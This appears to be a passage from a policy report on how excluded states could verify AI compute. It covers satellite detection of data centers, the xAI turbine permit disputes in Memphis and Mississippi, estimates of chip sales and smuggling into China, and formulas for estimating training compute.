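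The database's coverage grew from about 15 percent in November 2025 to 44 percent in September 2026. Some of what the database misses is in smaller or older sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site normally qualifies only if its planned IT power is at least about 100 MW, and most of the included sites began operating in 2024 or later. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States so that American sites dominate the database less.

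The database is still weighted toward the United States. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa alone have 37 of the 99 sites. This is partly because the United States has more large AI data centers than any other country, and partly because its public records make them easier to study. The estimates for Abilene and Omaha draw on regulatory filings, while those for Horinger and Ulanqab do not. An excluded state using the database would therefore learn more about the United States than about China.

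### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Epoch AI argues that large data centers can be found because their massive cooling equipment is hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without a known location. Both may be right, since an analyst has to choose the correct plot of land before looking for cooling equipment there, but will then often recognize it.

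Data centers can be harder to spot than China's missile silos, whose domes stood out in the empty desert, because a data center may stand in an industrial district among buildings of similar size. At $15 per square kilometer, sharp images of an area the size of Texas would cost more than $10 million, and analysts would have to repeat the search as construction continued.

A cheaper approach would be to look for large new construction sites in free images and buy high-resolution images of only the most suspicious sites. But such a search would also turn up many warehouses and factories. Software could help to sort them, but the Federation of American Scientists says that automated detection of data centers is still mostly a concept. It would need many training images, and data centers vary between companies and countries.

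Heat may offer another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data center's chips and cooling run constantly. Commercial thermal images are improving. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which should be enough to distinguish parts of a large site. The Pulitzer Center reports that journalists in Uruguay used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data center in Pando creates a heat island. They already knew where the building was, so their work doesn't show that heat can be used to find an unknown data center.

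Even a successful search might turn up many ordinary data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The work on Horinger is somewhat more encouraging, since the researchers ruled out the northern zone for having too little cooling for AI. Nobody has publicly confirmed that judgment, and it would be harder to make at an Amazon-style building without visible fans.

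Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements propose combining satellites with other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Satellite surveillance is their most common way of looking for hidden capacity, included in six, while monitoring power consumption and protecting whistleblowers are each included in five. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite and aerial images together with inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests collecting information from suppliers, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips.

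Excluded states could use only some of these methods on their own. They can buy images, read suppliers' public statements and listen to whistleblowers. Inspections need the host government's consent, and access to detailed data from its power grid usually would too. Two of the eight proposals also include signals intelligence, but few states could use it against the United States or China with much success. Suppliers may be the most promising source of information after images. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at $38 billion per GW of IT power, so even a 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion, and orders of that size involve many companies. But a government that made most of the equipment at home could leave much less for outsiders to find.

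Unconventional sites add uncertainty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers undersea facilities as one possible way to evade an agreement, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they would be.

A site just below the database's usual threshold can still be important, because it could have more computing power than any AI data center had in September 2024. With chips like those at Abilene, 100 MW of IT power supports about 124,000 H100e. Colossus 1, the largest AI data center at the time, had reached about 100,000, according to Epoch AI.

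Better chips will make this problem worse. The IT power of the largest known data center has doubled every ten months, but Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends continued, compute per megawatt would double about every two years. A site just under 100 MW could then hold twice as much compute as it could two years earlier, and monitors who could reliably find only larger sites might miss it. *How to Catch a GPU* raises a related problem, since a list of detection methods doesn't show whether the methods would still work if an agreement had to cover smaller amounts of compute and many more actors could break it.

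## Gas turbines photographed at xAI's Memphis data center

The chamber of commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, announced Colossus 1, the first large data center of Elon Musk's xAI, at a press conference in June 2024. Residents learned much less about how the company would power it. xAI brought in gas turbines, which burn natural gas to generate electricity and emit pollutants that contribute to smog. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law group, obtained aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. Opponents could then use American air pollution law against the company, with mixed results.

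### What permits existed before the flights

Neighbors saw the turbines first. On August 1, 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, for any permits covering the site, and the department found none. The department also confirmed that the turbines had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*.

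On August 26 SELC complained to the department on behalf of three local and environmental groups. Its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) notes that people could identify one turbine model from the edge of xAI's property and count the turbines in satellite images available by subscription. The letter also quotes a news story in which an unnamed source close to xAI claimed the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days" without a permit. According to Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, a speaker defending xAI's position at a 2025 webinar likewise said that temporary sources of pollution could stay in place for up to 364 days a year without a permit.

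xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, but no turbine had a permit until July, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025). Some later accounts mistake the application for a permit. For example, Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reported in April that xAI already had permission for 15. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company over supercomputer air* treated the 364-day exemption as settled law, although SELC disputed it.

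### The flights

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) worked with SouthWings, a network of volunteer pilots, and published the first photographs on April 9, 2025. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts the combined capacity of the 35 turbines at 422 MW, about the same as a public utility's gas power plant in nearby Brownsville. SELC argued that a plant this size needed a "major source permit" under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

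Days later, Memphis Mayor Paul Young said only 15 of the turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and SouthWings flew again with a thermal camera, which can distinguish running turbines from idle ones by their heat. SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

The total of 35 seems reliable, since the speaker at the webinar didn't dispute it and argued only that those turbines needed no permit. The thermal images are good evidence that 33 were running during the flight, but they don't show how many hours a year the turbines ran or how much power each produced. xAI could have started more turbines between the mayor's statement and the flight, though nothing suggests that it did.

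The difference would affect estimates of compute as well as pollution. If all the turbines were the same size, 15 could supply about 181 MW and 33 about 398 MW, so an analyst who accepted the mayor's figure might have underestimated the site's power supply by more than half.

Satellite measurements of the air provided less direct and less conclusive evidence than counting turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline of the dispute, cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. The site is near factories and another gas power plant, so a rise that small is weak evidence against any one source.

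### What the photographs changed in Memphis

SELC and its partners asked the Health Department for an emergency order to stop the turbines and urged it to reject xAI's application. Hundreds of people attended a public meeting on April 25, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. The department replied to SELC that the temporary turbines were not relevant to an application for 15 permanent ones, according to the Memphis Flyer.

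On June 17, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) notified xAI that the NAACP, a national civil rights organization, intended to sue in 60 days over the turbines. SELC says that xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that images still showed 24 turbines on site when the department issued the permit for 15 on July 2. The permit requires equipment that reduces nitrogen oxide emissions and expires on January 2, 2027.

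SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green. In December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal, Tri-State Defender reports. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) gives the reason as "mootness", meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. Several board members had expressed concern about the department's decisions, but the department never ordered xAI to shut down the temporary turbines.

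The images established the number of turbines and contradicted the mayor. They probably also strengthened the threat to sue, and xAI removed turbines soon after that threat. However, xAI had always called the turbines temporary and was paying for a substation to connect the site to the grid, so it might have removed them anyway. The images had less to do with the permit, since xAI had applied for it before the flights and the department granted it over the objections of the groups that used the photographs.

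### The dispute in Mississippi

On July 16, 2025, the day SELC filed its appeal, xAI affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It began installing turbines there to power Colossus 2. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI it needed no air permits because the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary". They stood on trailers and could stay for up to 12 months.

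Nobody needed an aircraft to discover these turbines. Neighbors began complaining about the noise in November 2025, which Southern Environmental Law Center calls the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running at Southaven. The number then grew quickly:

| Date | Site | Turbines reported | Air permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | None, application for 15 pending |
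| Early July 2025 | Memphis | 24 | 15 permanent turbines |
| December 2025 | Southaven | 27 | None |
| May 2026 | Southaven | 33 temporary | None for these, but 41 permanent turbines approved |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 temporary | None for these, but 41 permanent turbines approved |

On January 9, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standards for turbines. According to SELC, the revision states that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. No evidence connects the revision to the photographs. Later that month, the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone near the Southaven site. Its article *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* says the footage showed unpermitted turbines still running nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement.

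The state continued to accept xAI's position and in March approved 41 permanent turbines. In April the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court over the temporary ones. The complaint, NAACP (2026), alleges that the companies installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. In May the NAACP, represented by Earthjustice and SELC, asked for an injunction to shut the turbines down. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* counts 33 turbines by then and estimates their potential emissions at 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

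The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June and asked the court to dismiss it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI* reports that the department called the turbines a national security matter and said permitting was Mississippi's job. Judge Debra Brown let the government take part but refused on October 19 to dismiss the suit. She found that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Clean Air Act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

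On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* describes her three main findings: the plaintiffs had a right to sue under the act, the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, and suits of this kind did not violate the Constitution. The ruling was a serious setback for the claim that trailers made the turbines exempt, but not a final judgment that xAI had broken the law.

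Mississippi's regulators said the ruling did not bind them because they were not a party to the case. In November the state's permit board upheld the approval of the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). On November 30 the federal government asked the court to let it appeal the refusal to dismiss the suit (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). When Brown ruled in October, more than two years after SELC first complained about the turbines in Memphis, she had not yet decided on the injunction.

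xAI agreed with the state in July 2026 to remove all 69 temporary turbines. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, gives the company's timetable as a year. The lawsuit may have encouraged the agreement, but the state's own 12-month limit was also about to expire for the oldest turbines. Regulators later gave some of them five more months because the permanent turbines were late.

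### Why the count mattered

An image of 35 turbines can support a legal complaint because the law requires permits for them. SELC could compare the 35 turbines on site with the 15 in the permit application and the zero that had permits, without having to argue that 35 was too many for Memphis.

The comparison did not settle the dispute, because xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't count. That was a legal question, which better photographs could not have resolved. The same problem could arise under an agreement that limited compute. A government whose data center exceeded the limit might say that some of the chips were spares, or that it used them only for inference. Someone with the authority to interpret the agreement would have to decide whether those chips counted.

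Residents also needed standing, the legal right to bring a case. xAI argued that the plaintiffs lacked it because they could not prove direct personal injury, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The NAACP could argue that the pollution harmed its members near the turbines. Brown accepted that people who bring such suits act on their own behalf and seek penalties to redress their own injuries. Without standing, the NAACP would have had to rely on regulators who had already decided that xAI needed no permit.

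Mississippi regulators acted quickly after learning at a meeting on July 15, 2026, that MZX Tech had started building on about 30 acres (12 hectares) without the required water pollution permits. Inspectors visited the next day, and the agency sent two violation notices on August 10. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the company told investors the fines could reach $6.1 million, which equals 244 days of penalties at the maximum rate of $25,000 a day. Construction had apparently begun around the start of the year. Thirty acres cover about 1,200 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so outsiders could probably have seen the work months earlier, but only an agency or a court could have imposed a fine.

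### What an excluded state would lack

Suppose Brazil wanted to check whether an American data center had more power than its owner had announced. It could not fly a plane over the site without American permission, but it could buy satellite images. The newest commercial thermal satellite has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so a turbine on a 16-meter trailer would be four or five pixels long. Brazil might be able to tell whether a group of turbines was running, though perhaps not count each one.

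Brazil would then have information but lack the other two requirements of accountability, a standard and a consequence. No treaty limits the size of American data centers, and a company that builds more than it announced has not broken a promise to Brazil. Brazil also has no court or regulator that could order the owner to switch anything off. It could complain to the US government, but the US government took the company's side in the Mississippi case.

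A treaty that limited compute would give Brazil a standard for judging violations, but exceeding the limit would still need to have a consequence. Brown could call the government's national security concerns irrelevant to the case because the Clean Air Act gave residents their own right to sue. A compute treaty would need to give excluded states a similar right, such as the right to demand an inspection or to bring a claim before a tribunal whose rulings the leading AI powers had agreed to accept. Otherwise Brazil would have to rely on its own leverage, such as refusing to renew its participation in the treaty.

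Excluded states can still learn from lawsuits that other people bring. The NAACP's complaint listed the capacity of the first 27 Southaven turbines as at least 495 MW, which a foreign analyst could compare with an estimate from images. The U.S. government argued for dismissal to defend the power plant, and in doing so disclosed military information that no foreign government had the right to request. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that the military uses versions of xAI's Grok model for targeting and intelligence, and the Justice Department acknowledged their use in operations in Iran.

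## Tracking AI chips through sales, customs records and smuggling cases

Images of buildings and turbines show the capacity of one site at a time. To estimate how much compute a whole country has, analysts start from the number of chips that companies have sold and try to work out where they went. For the chips inside a country, the sum is

compute = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retired chips.

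Companies can also rent computing capacity abroad. Analysts count this capacity separately because the chips are in another country and their owner can cut off access.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on China and technology, estimates these terms as follows:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
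| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Total in China | 1.8 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total China can use | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The overall range runs roughly from the sum of the four lowest figures to the sum of the four highest. All four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either end, so the true 90 percent range is probably narrower. Smuggled and rented chips account for about three-quarters of the overall range's width.

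A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, separately estimated the compute needed to train and run China's AI models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be partly luck. A reader commenting under the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, fairly close to the total inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

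Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI deducts retired chips. This probably matters little so far, because most of the chips are only a few years old. If China had scrapped every A100 and A800 it bought legally, which are among the oldest chips counted, the total inside the country would fall by about 100,000 H100e, or less than 6 percent.

The choice of unit affects the total more. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 percent of an H100's computing speed, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e. But the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100e.

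### Counting legal sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of the chips that the largest designers have sold. For Nvidia, the researchers use the calculation

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip / average price.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter and often comments on how much came from each generation of chips. Prices come from news reports and industry analysts. In 2024, for example, analysts thought Nvidia had earned about $12 billion from H20s. At $12,000 each, that is about one million chips, with the computing power of about 150,000 H100s.

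Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a partial check of this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low, possibly because the researchers had assumed too high a price or assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

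That is a good result for a method based on published accounts, but a 15 percent error in Blackwell sales is about 460,000 chips. Each is roughly as fast as 2.5 H100s, so the error comes to 1.15 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Analysts therefore can't find smuggled chips by subtracting known owners' chips from Nvidia's sales, and have to look directly for evidence of smuggling.

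Listed Chinese companies also publish useful accounts. Cambricon, a chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips that were not for data centers, which left some 110,000 AI chips, or roughly 29,000 H100e. The 2024 figures are consistent with each other. Cambricon's largest customer, which many people think was ByteDance, provided 79 percent of its revenue, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the 25,000 AI chips Cambricon sold that year, or about 80 percent.

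### Huawei and the shortage of memory

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that the company has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, at least on paper. Huawei's output is harder to estimate than Nvidia's. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts and estimates about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China. A government that relied on the US figure without knowing this might underestimate Huawei's production by three-quarters.

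Estimates for past years have also changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a report that Huawei had made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024. The sales database's estimate is now about 400,000, plus 50,000 of the newer 910C.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) offers a separate check. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. The most powerful AI chips need it, and China makes very little, so an analyst can estimate how many chips the supply allows:

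maximum chips = usable HBM available to Huawei / HBM per chip.

To estimate the supply, Epoch AI starts with the number of silicon wafers that Chinese manufacturers devote to high-bandwidth memory. It then adjusts for defective memory, the share that goes to other chip designers, and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip. This gives an estimate of about 240,000 Huawei chips for 2026.

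Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of these (750,000) would use a slower kind of memory that is easier to obtain than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 would use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 would use HBM smuggled more recently. The supply of domestic HBM therefore limits only the remaining 16 percent.

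Memory limits chip production less strictly than fissile material limits warheads, because Huawei can redesign a chip to use other memory and accept weaker performance. The memory shortage is still good evidence about the gap between China and the United States. Even with all these sources, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

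### How researchers estimate smuggling

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the American think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024. They collected cases from six news outlets, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. They also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces for chips that the United States bars companies from selling to China. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but two sellers may advertise the same chips or claim stock they don't have. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

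Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) models two ways of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company that orders many chips directly from server makers and ships some of them to China. The model assigns a range to each unknown, such as the number of these companies and the size of their orders, and repeatedly draws random values from those ranges. The median result was about 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

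Epoch AI's own study estimates smuggling in 2024 and 2025 from both ends of the trade. At the export end, indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e left legitimate channels. The researchers reduce this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. They then divide it by the share of smuggling they think has been exposed, 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

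The estimate depends largely on the share of smuggling that investigators detected. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so the researchers drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but each might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The central estimate is 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the export end. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

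The combined interval is narrower than either of the original two, partly because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, so errors in one tend to offset errors in the other. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated. But the two methods use some of the same cases, and both depend on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

The next table adds the smuggling figures from Epoch AI to the central estimates for legal imports, domestic production and rented capacity from ChinaTalk.

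| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Total in China (H100e) | Smuggled share of total in China | Total with rented capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.65 million | 18 percent | 2.7 million |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 33 percent | 3.1 million |
| 1.6 million | 3.0 million | 54 percent | 4.0 million |

Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore changes the estimated total inside China by a factor of 1.8. Another state could not tell from these figures whether China had kept to a limit of 2.5 million H100e.

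Estimates of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent are about as uncertain. ChinaTalk built its estimate from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The four largest American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In 2026 the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that the employees arranged for $2.5 billion worth of servers to go to a foreign firm, which the indictment calls "Company-1", and that brokers then sent most of them to China. According to prosecutors, Company-1 had no room to store or use that many servers.

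Parts of the story were already known. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion in banned Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers as popular on the black market. Epoch AI could not determine how many of the servers the newspaper described were also in the indictment, so adding the newspaper's figure to the indictment's might count some chips twice.

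The amount of compute involved is also unclear. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. But the indictment specifies only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. That is a fifth of the total, or about 29,000 H100e. Because prosecutors also wrote that most of the servers went to China, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. These remain allegations, but after the news ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

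Sales records often list only the first buyer, but import records can show where the chips went next. For example, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. These figures are consistent, since they imply a normal price of about $34,000 per chip. Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 of the company's chips at its data centers.

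The gap of 50,000 chips doesn't prove smuggling. Some might have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not checked, and Epoch AI allows that none may have gone to China. Any that were still in Southeast Asia and serving Chinese customers would count as rented capacity.

These two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If a court or further reporting showed that either was much smaller, the estimate for the whole country could fall sharply. Customs records would not settle how large the cases were, because smugglers can falsify them. According to CNAS, sellers have described labeling shipments as tea or toys.

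### Which countries the research serves

Most research on chip smuggling aims to help the United States enforce its export controls. CNAS recommends a larger budget for the Commerce Department's export control bureau, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that would let owners prove that their chips are not in China. ChinaTalk wants American cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers so that Washington can "monitor our adversary."

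This is not accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, because China has not accepted the standard. Epoch AI notes that selling the banned chips isn't illegal there. Third countries may still want to know how many chips China has, but researchers who aim to measure violations of American law will concentrate on what that law forbids.

Information about American companies comes mostly from what they tell investors, and it can be much more precise. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, told the US securities regulator it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. It then reported its capacity every quarter. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, the researchers multiplied the chips in use by typical rental prices and got revenue of $4.9 billion,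 close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

The largest American companies disclose less. Nvidia says about half of its data center revenue comes from a few big customers but doesn't give each one's share. Financial analysts estimate the shares, and Epoch AI compares these estimates with each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. This works better for Microsoft and Meta than for Google and Amazon, which also use chips they design themselves.

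### Could an excluded state check a limit on American chips?

Suppose the United States promised other countries that none of its companies would own more than two million H100e. Any government could look up the estimates in Epoch AI's data, which is free to use. Most intervals in its sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. If the estimate for one company were equally uncertain, an excluded state could be fairly confident of a breach only above an estimate of three million H100e.

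Tracking chip sales would have a good chance of revealing a breach as large as one million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about 400,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost roughly $15 billion at the prices Epoch AI assumes, or a fifth of what Meta spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. To hide such a purchase, a listed company would have to mislead its investors, which is a crime, and the seller would have to omit the revenue from its accounts or disguise it. These disclosures come from insiders, but they are risky to falsify because they are made to investors.

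Satellite images provide a further check. For xAI, Epoch AI based its ownership estimate on its estimates for the two Colossus sites, which totaled about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It also estimated that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of that year, and compared this with the roughly 250,000 it thought were installed at Abilene, Oracle's largest project. Oracle could plausibly have put about half of its new chips there, but if the site had appeared to hold a million, one of the two estimates would have been wrong.

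However, a limit on ownership might miss the companies that matter most. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the database assigns those chips to Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a newer database that estimates how much compute five American developers use. It relies on the developers' own disclosures about power where available, so the excluded state would partly have to trust the companies it wants to check.

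Epoch AI can't fully determine who owns roughly a quarter of the compute Nvidia has sold, though much of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies. Based on Epoch AI's figures for sales up to October 2025, that quarter is about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China can use. A secret government data center could account for part of it without contradicting any published number. Simple mistakes can also distort the estimates by a large amount. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected one that had added about one million H100 equivalents to the world total.

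These disclosures could also stop. Companies publish them to attract investors, and much of what researchers find most useful, such as Nvidia's comments on its customers, is voluntary. A limit on chips would give companies a reason to say less, and their government could classify the rest, as the Pentagon did when it stopped listing countries in its budget for nuclear storage sites. Excluded states would therefore do better to write disclosure rules into any agreement than to assume this information will remain available.

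Other governments would have the least success counting China's chips, because so much of the total is uncertain. But some of them have information that neither the United States nor China fully controls. ChinaTalk identifies a data center that Oracle and ByteDance use in Johor, Malaysia, as the biggest unknown in its estimate of China's rented capacity. Malaysia can inspect that site and require its operator to report how many chips it contains. Singapore has already arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. If these governments shared their import and inspection records with one another, they could count some of China's rented chips without waiting for Washington or Beijing to publish data.

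## What outsiders can learn about training runs

Chip counts don't show what a company used its chips for, which matters for any rule about training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a US executive order that temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To check a rule like that, an outsider would have to estimate the compute used to train a particular model.

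### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. This estimate leaves out some smaller terms.

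The other method, the hardware formula, multiplies the number of chips by the speed each achieves and by the training time. Analysts usually know only the peak speed, so they also have to estimate utilization, the share of that peak the chips reach on useful work. Utilization is always below 100 percent because chips have to wait for data and for one another.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) published enough about its V3 model for anyone to use both formulas. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, it processed 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

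6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations.

An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would have got a figure 18 times too high.

Pretraining also took 2.664 million hours of work by H800 chips, or 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. If it calculates as fast as an H100, its peak is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so

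utilization = 3.29 × 10²⁴ / (9.59 × 10⁹ × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 35 percent.

Utilization is 17 percent when measured against the peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as high. DeepSeek mixed 8-bit and more precise arithmetic, so neither peak is quite the right comparison.

Suppose an analyst had known the chip-hours but not the number of tokens, and had assumed 40 percent utilization. The hardware formula would have given 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations with the 16-bit peak, which is 16 percent too high, or 7.6 × 10²⁴ with the 8-bit peak, which is more than twice the right answer. Even the higher estimate is less than a tenth of the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶, so the error would not have mattered under that rule, though it would have for a model close to the threshold.

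Outsiders can check some of DeepSeek's inputs. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters. The chip-hours also fit the company's statement that it used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have taken 54 days. But nobody outside the company can count the tokens or the hours, and a developer that wanted to mislead could publish false but consistent figures. The formulas would reveal the deception only if the developer were careless, for example by publishing figures that implied a utilization above 100 percent. The published hours also exclude earlier research and experiments.

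### When developers publish less

V3 is an example from 2024, and the largest American developers don't publish these inputs for their best models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers and other sources often don't report training compute directly, so Epoch's researchers have to estimate it and attach a confidence label.

For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, the researchers started from what was known about the training of Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up. Epoch AI arrived at 246 million H100-hours. To estimate the electricity, it multiplied the hours by an H100's maximum power of 700 watts, by 2.03 for other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads, and by about three-quarters because chips seldom draw their maximum:

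246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh.

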